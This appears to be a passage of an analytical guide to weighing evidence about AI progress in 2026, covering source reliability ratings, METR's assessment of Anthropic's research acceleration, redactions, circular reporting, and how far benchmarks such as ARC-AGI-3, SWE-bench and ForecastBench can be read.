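- **The evidence that the problem was unsolved.** In October, this was a label on a website that reflected one person's reading. In May, there was a long public record. The best construction had hardly improved since 1946, and Noga Alon, one of the nine, believed that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem.

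An analyst could not have told the two claims apart by their source. Both came from OpenAI, and Sellke, who wrote one of the October posts, also helped arrange the outside checking in May. An analyst who decided after October to ignore OpenAI's claims about Erdős problems would have missed one of the most important results of the following year.

Insisting on the two highest grades of verification would not have helped either, because neither announcement had them on its first day. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, describes what happened next in a blog post that skybrian quotes at length in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had a Lean version of the proof. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* presents this version as formal verification of the result, but Buzzard found that it assumed a theorem whose proof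 takes more than 100 pages. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete version that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. An AI model had written its 1.2 million lines of code in three weeks, and the proof is now in plby's *Erdos90*, a public code repository.

Even when a machine check is perfect, a reader can misjudge the result without looking at the exact statement that was proved. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* describes another complete Lean proof, of a one-page argument by the mathematician L. Alpöge. This proof also disproves a form of Erdős's conjecture, but it shows only that for any chosen *C*, some arrangements of points have more than *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) unit distances, which is weaker than OpenAI's result with a fixed *δ*. An analyst who logged both as "unit distance conjecture disproved, checked in Lean" would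 have recorded two different theorems as the same result.

In September, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) described an independent repetition by a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Working without internet access, the system completed 15 rounds of exploration and then produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach as OpenAI's proof. This suggests that the capability was not unique to one company's model. The repetition is weaker evidence than a first discovery, though, because the researchers picked a problem they already knew AI could solve.

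### When experts agree on the result

The nine mathematicians agreed that the May proof was correct but disagreed about what it meant. Arul Shankar thought it showed that AI can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believed a similar group of experts would have found the counterexample if asked to look for one. Even OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

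Timothy Gowers's reaction shows how much an interpretation can depend on the precise result. In Alon and colleagues, Gowers recalls misunderstanding Bubeck on a Zoom call and thinking that AI had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn the next morning that AI had disproved it. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

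Gowers still bet that progress would continue, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected. In July 2026, AI found a counterexample that settled a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard checked the Lean proof in less than five minutes. One of his colleagues later said that such an easy counterexample only showed that people had not thought about the question enough. The result fits Gowers's prediction of continued progress, but testing his other prediction requires a rule for deciding when a problem was "easier than expected", because otherwise a sceptic can say this of any problem after AI has solved it.

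Wood also warned that a single success leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, so the log should include an entry for the rest of the collection. One success in ten attempts would lead to a very different forecast for the next problem than one in five hundred.

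## Judging how far to trust a source

Much of the best evidence about AI progress is inside companies, where outsiders cannot check it. The analyst then has to decide how far to believe whoever reports it. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. What can the source observe?
2. What does it gain if people believe it?
3. What does it lose if it is wrong?
4. Does it choose which results to publish?
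5. Is its report independent of the others?

People often know one thing well but report on another. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Staff can observe their own work, but an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still wait weeks for a training run, so research overall may speed up by less. People may also misjudge their own speed. In a trial that METR (2025) ran with early-2025 tools, software developers believed AI was making them faster, but their tasks took 19% longer. Newer data from METR (2026) suggest that later models do speed developers up, but this doesn't show that developers can accurately estimate by how much.

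The consequences of making a false claim depend on where it appears as well as who makes it. A company that exaggerates on social media risks embarrassment, but US law makes it liable to investors for materially false statements in the filing for a share sale.

A source can mislead without writing anything false by choosing what to publish. If a laboratory runs ten benchmarks and announces only the best three scores, all three may be accurate but still make its model look better than the full ten would. Readers can ask whether the source would have published the opposite result.

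### The Admiralty system

Intelligence services rate a source separately from each piece of information it provides. The Admiralty system, which began in British naval intelligence and which NATO later adopted, grades the source's reliability with a letter and the information's credibility with a number.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
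| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a rating, so they are not the worst grades. Because the two scales are separate, a good source can pass on a doubtful item (B4) and a poor source can pass on a true one (E1). OpenAI's two announcements about Erdős problems would have had similar letters for the source, but the one in May 2026 deserved a much better number for the item.

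The little research on how people use the system is mostly discouraging. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied ratings from a US Army exercise in 1968 and found that the great majority paired A with 1, B with 2 and so on. The second rating therefore added little, though this doesn't prove that the raters confused the two scales, since good sources usually supply true information. In 1975, Samet asked Army intelligence officers what probabilities they attached to the ratings. Their answers varied widely and depended more on the number than on the letter.

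Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) ran two experiments, with 25 and 27 professional analysts, who used only the ratings given to a piece of information to judge how likely it was to be accurate. The more the letter and the number conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with each other, and the less consistently each one judged the same combination when it was repeated. The system therefore works worst on mixed cases such as B4 and E1, which are the reason for having two scales.

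An analyst can reduce the problem by writing a one-line reason for each rating. The reason for the letter should not mention the claim, and the reason for the number should not mention the source's reputation. Anyone who passes a rating on should add a probability, because "possibly true" could mean 30% to one reader and 60% to another.

### How much is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

A threshold in Anthropic's safety policy makes this question more precise. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

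The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers models up to 15 July, puts the acceleration of progress at less than a factor of 2. That could mean 1.1, at which two years' progress takes nearly 22 months, or 1.97, at which it takes a little over 12. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic also wrote in the private version that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2.

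In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's public statement to that effect was therefore probably true, but it left out how close the call was. In May, METR had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a weak staff survey. The August report gets a C2 in the Admiralty system. The 2 reflects only whether the statement is literally true, because the system has no grade for a true statement that omits the most useful information.

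Anthropic revised its securities filing twice in the weeks before a planned share sale. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

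The filing is good evidence that Anthropic's management expects a doubling, because a false statement about its expectations could be expensive. It is weaker evidence that the doubling will happen, and it doesn't show that one has already happened. Zinner points out that the company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

The admission is also not clearly against the company's interest. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the original filing had 90 pages on risk, and a company that warns investors of something is harder to sue when it happens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads AI-driven research as the company's core business plan, which would make acceleration a selling point. But meeting the threshold also brings extra security and monitoring work. The filing gets a B3.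 Strictly, the letter rates the source, so both company documents should have the same one, but the legal penalties are a good reason to rate them separately.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

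The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.8 times the old pace.

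Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR works in a building that also hosts some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR disclosed that one member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access.

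Given these ties, one would expect the report to be easy on Anthropic. The headline finding is weak evidence for or against such bias, because the company's chief executive had been warning about acceleration since September. The finding that the public August report understated the acceleration is stronger evidence against bias, since an evaluator that wanted to please the company could have left it out. METR's estimate gets a B2.

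**A commentator without access.** In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published on 6 November, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, so the post is a careful reading of public documents with no new observations of Anthropic. It gets a C3. Four days later, the filing also stated that Anthropic had met the threshold, but this was based on expectation, so it does not confirm that progress had already doubled.

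| Source | Claim | Rating | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | The acceleration was below a factor of 2 | C2 | The public wording hid a private figure close to 2 |
| Anthropic's filing, November | The company expects progress to double | B3 | It published no forecasts to support this |
| METR, November | Progress is about twice as fast | B2 | Readers cannot see most of the best evidence |
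| Cotra, November | Anthropic has already crossed the threshold | C3 | The author had no access |

Another analyst could reasonably rate any of these sources one grade higher or lower. Together, the sources support a roughly twofold acceleration on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 is still possible, and they suggest that AI is probably the main cause.

### How much a redaction matters

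Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a more general reason, that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

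How a company uses its right to redact matters more than whether it has that right. Anthropic could have vetoed an October review of another part of its risk report or cut material from it, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that it removed nothing. METR's report on GPT-5 had redactions, but Sato, writing for METR, explained that none affected the conclusions. Readers have little reason to discount either report for redaction, but the hidden material was central to the November assessment.

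One way to set the discount is to estimate the probability twice, first from the public evidence alone and then assuming the evaluator read the hidden evidence correctly. Suppose that, from the public evidence, a reader gives a 60% chance that Anthropic's progress was at least 1.5 times its old pace, and would give 90% if METR's reading of the hidden evidence were certainly right. If the reader is 70% confident in that reading and would otherwise rely on the public evidence alone, the result is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%. With no confidence in METR's reading, the reader would stay at 60%.

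The discount should also differ between conclusions in the same report. The estimate that progress has roughly doubled needs only a modest discount, because METR published the benchmark trend. The 80% share for AI needs a larger one, because it depends more on judgment and on evidence that readers cannot see. Predictions about future progress need the largest. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks and the forecasts for future models.

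Readers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that the hidden evidence must be dramatic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. But METR writes that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

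Relying on an evaluator's opaque judgment causes problems even when the evaluator is right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards that way. Forecasters similarly cannot learn which kinds of internal evidence predict progress if they never see any.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI did not mention in the first versions of its paper that OpenAI had funded the work. It added the information on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. No earlier model had scored more than 2%.

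In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who supplied the problems had not known about the funding. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six major contributors had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known. Critics also worried about the score, because a company that holds the problems and answers could train on them or use them in subtler ways, such as choosing between versions of a model.

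Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu wrote that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI was holding back a separate set of problems as a check. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it ran its own test.

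The reply dealt well with the failure to disclose, but a verbal promise is weak protection. The problems held back from OpenAI were more useful. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own figure. That gap is not good evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model with more computing power. In a more informative comparison from early 2026, on a later and harder set of FrontierMath problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it could not (50%). If access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. The samples are small and one group may have been easier, but the result is evidence against the most serious accusation.

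An analyst in December 2024 should have given OpenAI's 25% score less weight after learning who owned the problems, because the score was uncertain until someone else could check it. This is true even though the suspicion about training now looks wrong.

### Interests on every side

A source's stake in a question is a reason to check its estimates, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. Anthropic's public August report made the acceleration of progress look smaller than its private figures did. The company had a reason to exaggerate, since fast progress attracts investors, but it also had a reason to stay below a threshold that would bring new duties. An analyst who automatically lowered every company estimate of progress would have made this one less accurate.

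Sceptics have interests too. A writer who attracts subscribers by doubting AI may lose some of those subscribers by reporting a breakthrough, and an academic whose theory implies a limit on current methods has built a career on that theory. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, benefits if people believe humans still forecast better than machines. Critics of AI companies sometimes run, advise or hold shares in competing ones.

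Forecasters also have an interest in having their past forecasts proved right. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate of about 2 times contradicted its team's earlier view, so it is somewhat more convincing than the same estimate from someone who had predicted it. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the finding, so he had less reason to look for faults in it.

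### Counting one origin once

A reader could have come across METR's finding seven times in six days, although only METR had examined Anthropic's data. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Scripps News ran an Associated Press story about it the same day, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny, Lorica and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) followed on 6 November, Mowshowitz on the 9th and Brinsa on the 10th.

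Intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when repeats of a claim appear to confirm the original. The Admiralty system is vulnerable to this because it gives its best number, 1, to items that other sources confirm.

Suppose METR would be four times as likely to publish this finding if it were true as if it were false. A reader who starts at even odds should then move to four to one, or 80%. A reader who mistakenly treats all seven reports as independent would multiply the odds by four for each report and reach 16,384 to one, or more than 99.99%, on the same evidence.

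Repeated reports of the same source are harder to recognise when the details change. Scripps News wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but that sentence left out the limit to well-specified tasks. EconoTimes put the benchmark figure, 1.9, in its headline, while others led with METR's overall judgment of about 2. Someone who saw both could mistake them for two separate estimates that nearly agree.

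An analyst can trace a claim by following links back to whoever made the observation. If there are no links, an unusual figure such as 1.97 often identifies the origin. The analyst then enters the original in the log once, and adds an entry for a repeat only to record what is new in it. Zinner's article, for example, adds a comparison of three versions of the securities filing.

Some sources are only partly independent. METR did its own analysis and reached its own conclusions, but it used Anthropic's data, as did the August report and the filing. If Anthropic's internal scores are misleading, all three could be wrong together. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one report alone, but much weaker than three independent reports would be. Results from public models would be a better check, but they are less clear. Mowshowitz, who believes the acceleration is real, accepts that someone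 who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

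## What a benchmark score does and does not show

METR based much of its public estimate of Anthropic's pace on benchmark scores, and a lot of other evidence about AI progress comes from them too. A score records how one system did on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. Forecasters usually want to know something broader, such as whether AI can do a job, so they have to check how far the score supports the broader conclusion.

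### What is in the test

People often treat SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to open-source software, as a measure of programming ability. According to Epoch AI, a model receives the code from before the repair and a description of the problem. The model writes a fix, and a program runs tests to see whether it works. So the model does not have to notice the problem or decide whether it is worth solving.

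The repairs are also small. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the human repairs in its sample changed about 17 lines on average. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code.) A high score is good evidence that AI can make small, well-described repairs, but weak evidence that it can design a large program.

A model may also score well because it saw the answers during training. To reduce this risk, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning puzzles, keeps some tasks unpublished. It reports record scores only on those tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Forecasting benchmarks can avoid the problem by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. Tests on past events are riskier, because the outcome may be in the model's training data or turn up in a web search.

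### One model, two scores

The newest puzzles in the series, ARC-AGI-3, are simple games without instructions. A system has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that it did so only with a special test setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by Mowshowitz.

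The difference comes from elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing time and surrounding software that testers use to get a model's best performance. OpenAI had found the cause in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% despite having solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low score to the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

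After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest moves instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

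OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize then found a similar effect in its own tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for both setups on games that ARC Prize had not published.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games, tested by OpenAI) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
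| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with extra reasoning turned off, far above its best result on the standard setup with reasoning at the maximum. The adapted runs were also cheaper, with the best one costing about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

Some news coverage drew too strong a conclusion from the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that OpenAI's headline figure depended on the setup. But the adapted setup let the model keep its own reasoning without giving it hints or outside tools. The same two changes to the setup had brought GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3%, so most of the remaining improvement must have come from the newer model. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not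 claim that Astra was AGI.

Which score to use depends on the forecasting question. The standard setup is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in that setup. The adapted setup is closer to how people use the model in OpenAI's products. It is also closer to how people play the games, since human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. Forecasters who want to know whether AI can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people should therefore use the adapted score.

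The worst choice is to mix scores from the two setups. A chart that starts with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and ends with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% shows a rise of 92 points in about two months, but 37 of those points come from changing the setup. On the standard setup, the rise was 55 points, still extremely fast. Forecasters should also check the setup behind low scores. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on the standard setup, and anyone who took this as proof that AI could barely learn new games would have been badly surprised by the end of the year.

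### People, errors, attempts and ceilings

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true because the first figure describes what people could do as a group, and the second describes how efficiently a typical person played. In the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, "100%" meant that at least two people had solved each task, out of the two to ten who tried it.

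About 500 members of the public played the ARC-AGI-3 games, and ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels. This shows that it was more efficient than the typical player who completed the level, but not how it compares with expert players.

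An AI's result can depend heavily on which humans it is compared with. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, a bot that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. But most of them answered only some of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bot also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than 75% of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

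A benchmark score can have a wide margin of error. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* puts the model's 50% time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of the range is 4.7 times the bottom, or about 2.2 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, that is nearly 16 months of progress, so two models released six months apart could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

A benchmark score depends on how many attempts the system gets at each problem. A system that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A company could publish either figure. The higher one is useful when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct answer, but misleading when the user has to choose among ten plausible answers.

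Many attempts by different competitors have the same effect. The 2025 ARC Prize contest received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and the best of so many entries was probably luckier than average. But luck can't explain the rise in the winning ARC-AGI-2 score that Faisal reports, from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as saturating both ARC-AGI-3 and the hardest level of FrontierMath, where it scored 98%. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the top that it no longer separates systems. GPT-6.2 Astra could improve on its predecessor by only 0.1 points on the adapted setup for ARC-AGI-3, but it improved by 7.6 points on the standard setup. An analyst who looked only at the adapted scores might conclude that progress had stopped.

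The highest achievable score can also be below 100%, because some tasks have faulty answer keys and some judges are inconsistent. For forecasting, nobody knows what the highest achievable score is, since some events are unpredictable even with perfect judgment.

### From passing tests to usable code

METR's study of SWE-bench Verified is a good test of whether benchmark success carries over to real work. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for three of the benchmark's twelve projects. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each fix. Most of the fixes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

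The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. To measure that inconsistency, METR had them review 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counted as 50%. The AI systems' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores with this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

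Many of the rejected fixes worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the original problem, and the automatic tests missed these failures. A forecaster who cares about working software could ignore some of the style complaints, but not these failures.

Halving every SWE-bench score from now on would be a mistake. The AI systems had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects better prompting would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the gap could be quite different for models from late 2026.

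There is also little evidence on whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but this result depends on which models are included. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, too uncertain to show a trend.

Measuring real work directly also has problems. When METR repeated its trial of how AI affects developers' speed, some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. METR therefore believes the raw data probably understate the speed-up.

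### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, and a dispute over its results in 2026 involved nearly all of these checks. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and gives forecasters 500 questions in each round, half of each type:

- **Dataset questions** come from templates that a program fills in with regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics or counts of armed conflicts. A typical question might be whether a share price will be higher in a month.
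- **Market questions** come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. They cover events such as elections, and forecasters can see the platform's own probability, or "price", from ten days before the forecasts are due.

Epoch AI notes that training data can't contain the answers, because the events have not happened when the systems make their forecasts.

Different forecasters answer different questions, so plain Brier scores would favor forecasters who were given easier ones. ForecastBench therefore uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. Suppose the market gives an event 70%, a forecaster gives it 80%, and it happens. The market's error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the forecaster's is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04,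 so the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

The benchmark has much less data on human forecasters than on AI systems. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), which analysed 423,396 market forecasts from the benchmark, found that 39 superforecasters had taken part once, on 21 July 2024. Results are known for 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions. On the market questions, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. AI systems have since answered up to 3,076 market questions each, none of them among the humans' 57, so the whole comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment.

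Dominus checked whether the humans' mix of questions gave them an unfair advantage. It did not seem to, because correcting for the mix changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

A forecaster's score on the benchmark's public scale can also change without any change in their forecasts. The scale, called the Brier Index, converts adjusted scores so that 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the same superforecaster forecasts scored only 75.6, because the index depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions and the newer ones were harder. The top AI system was then at 76.6, and comparing this with the superforecasters' April score of 80.3 would wrongly suggest that they were still well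 ahead.

### What "parity" meant

In early July 2026, the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argued that AI had reached the level of the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute responded later that month with its own results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported that several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

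A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave *p* = 0.41. If they were, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the tested direction, about 41% of the time, so there is no good reason to reject equal accuracy. The *p*-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

But a high *p*-value can also mean that there is too little data to detect a difference between two forecasters. Dominus's figures for market questions allow an estimate of how large an undetected difference could be. In August, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters' was −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs roughly from a 0.029 lead for Cassi to a 0.020 lead for the superforecasters.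 Both leads are larger than the superforecasters' 0.017 lead over the market, so the results are compatible with equality but also with a difference large enough to matter in either direction.

Collecting more AI forecasts can't solve this problem, because about half of the uncertainty comes from the 57 human answers. To support a claim of equality, the institute would have to decide how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data from both the AI and the humans to rule out a difference of that size or larger.

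The institute was careful about most of this. It wrote "likely" in its title, mentioned the overlapping intervals, and warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It also noted that the benchmark is not saturated, since AI systems could still become more accurate than superforecasters.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied about a week later in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but its arguments are worth checking one by one.

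Its main criticism was that the institute had compared AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. This is a serious weakness. The superforecasters may not have improved much in two years, but nobody can compare how they and the AI systems would have done on the same questions, so the error could favour either side.

Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone and had hardly updated their forecasts. It cited research from the Good Judgment Project in which teams did consistently better than individuals. This suggests that ForecastBench underestimates what a client would get from a team of superforecasters. But the benchmark uses the median of the group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict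 the future* complained that this was unfair to AI, because it compared one model with a crowd. Cassi's system combines several models, so its comparison with the superforecasters is closer to one between two groups.

The third objection was that the questions suit AI. Dataset questions do, because AI can quickly look up large amounts of data. Good Judgment argued that many market questions are similar, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The objection is only partly convincing, because a sports database can show who scored more only after the tournament. Still, Good Judgment's clients ask very different questions, about new political crises or risks with little data, and ForecastBench provides little evidence of how well AI can forecast those.

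Finally, Good Judgment suspected that AI systems were copying the market. In an earlier analysis by the institute, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in line. Good Judgment also described a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

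Copying the price is a problem for ordinary models. The institute ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Their typical Brier Index was 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Dominus calculated that submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9, so these models would have done better by copying it exactly.

This can't fully explain Cassi's result, however. A system that copied the market price on the due date would get an adjusted score of zero, and one that copied the older price it was shown would do slightly worse. Cassi scored −0.0220, which is better than both. Its system may well start from the price but seems to improve on it. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and at least one of them wrote about using the price as a guide.

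### How 527 entrants produce lucky winners

Cassi's lead over the market could also be luck, because so many systems have taken part. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price. If all of them were exactly as accurate as the market, a test at the 5% level would still show a statistically significant win for about 5% of them, or 26 entries, by chance.

In practice there should be fewer lucky winners, because most of the entries were much worse than the market. Dominus found that 437 were significantly worse, which leaves 90 that could plausibly be as good as the market. The test also split the 5% equally between false wins and false losses, so we would expect about 0.025 × 90 = 2.2 lucky winners. Two entries appeared to beat the market, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. After a standard correction for the number of tests, no entry had demonstrably beaten it.

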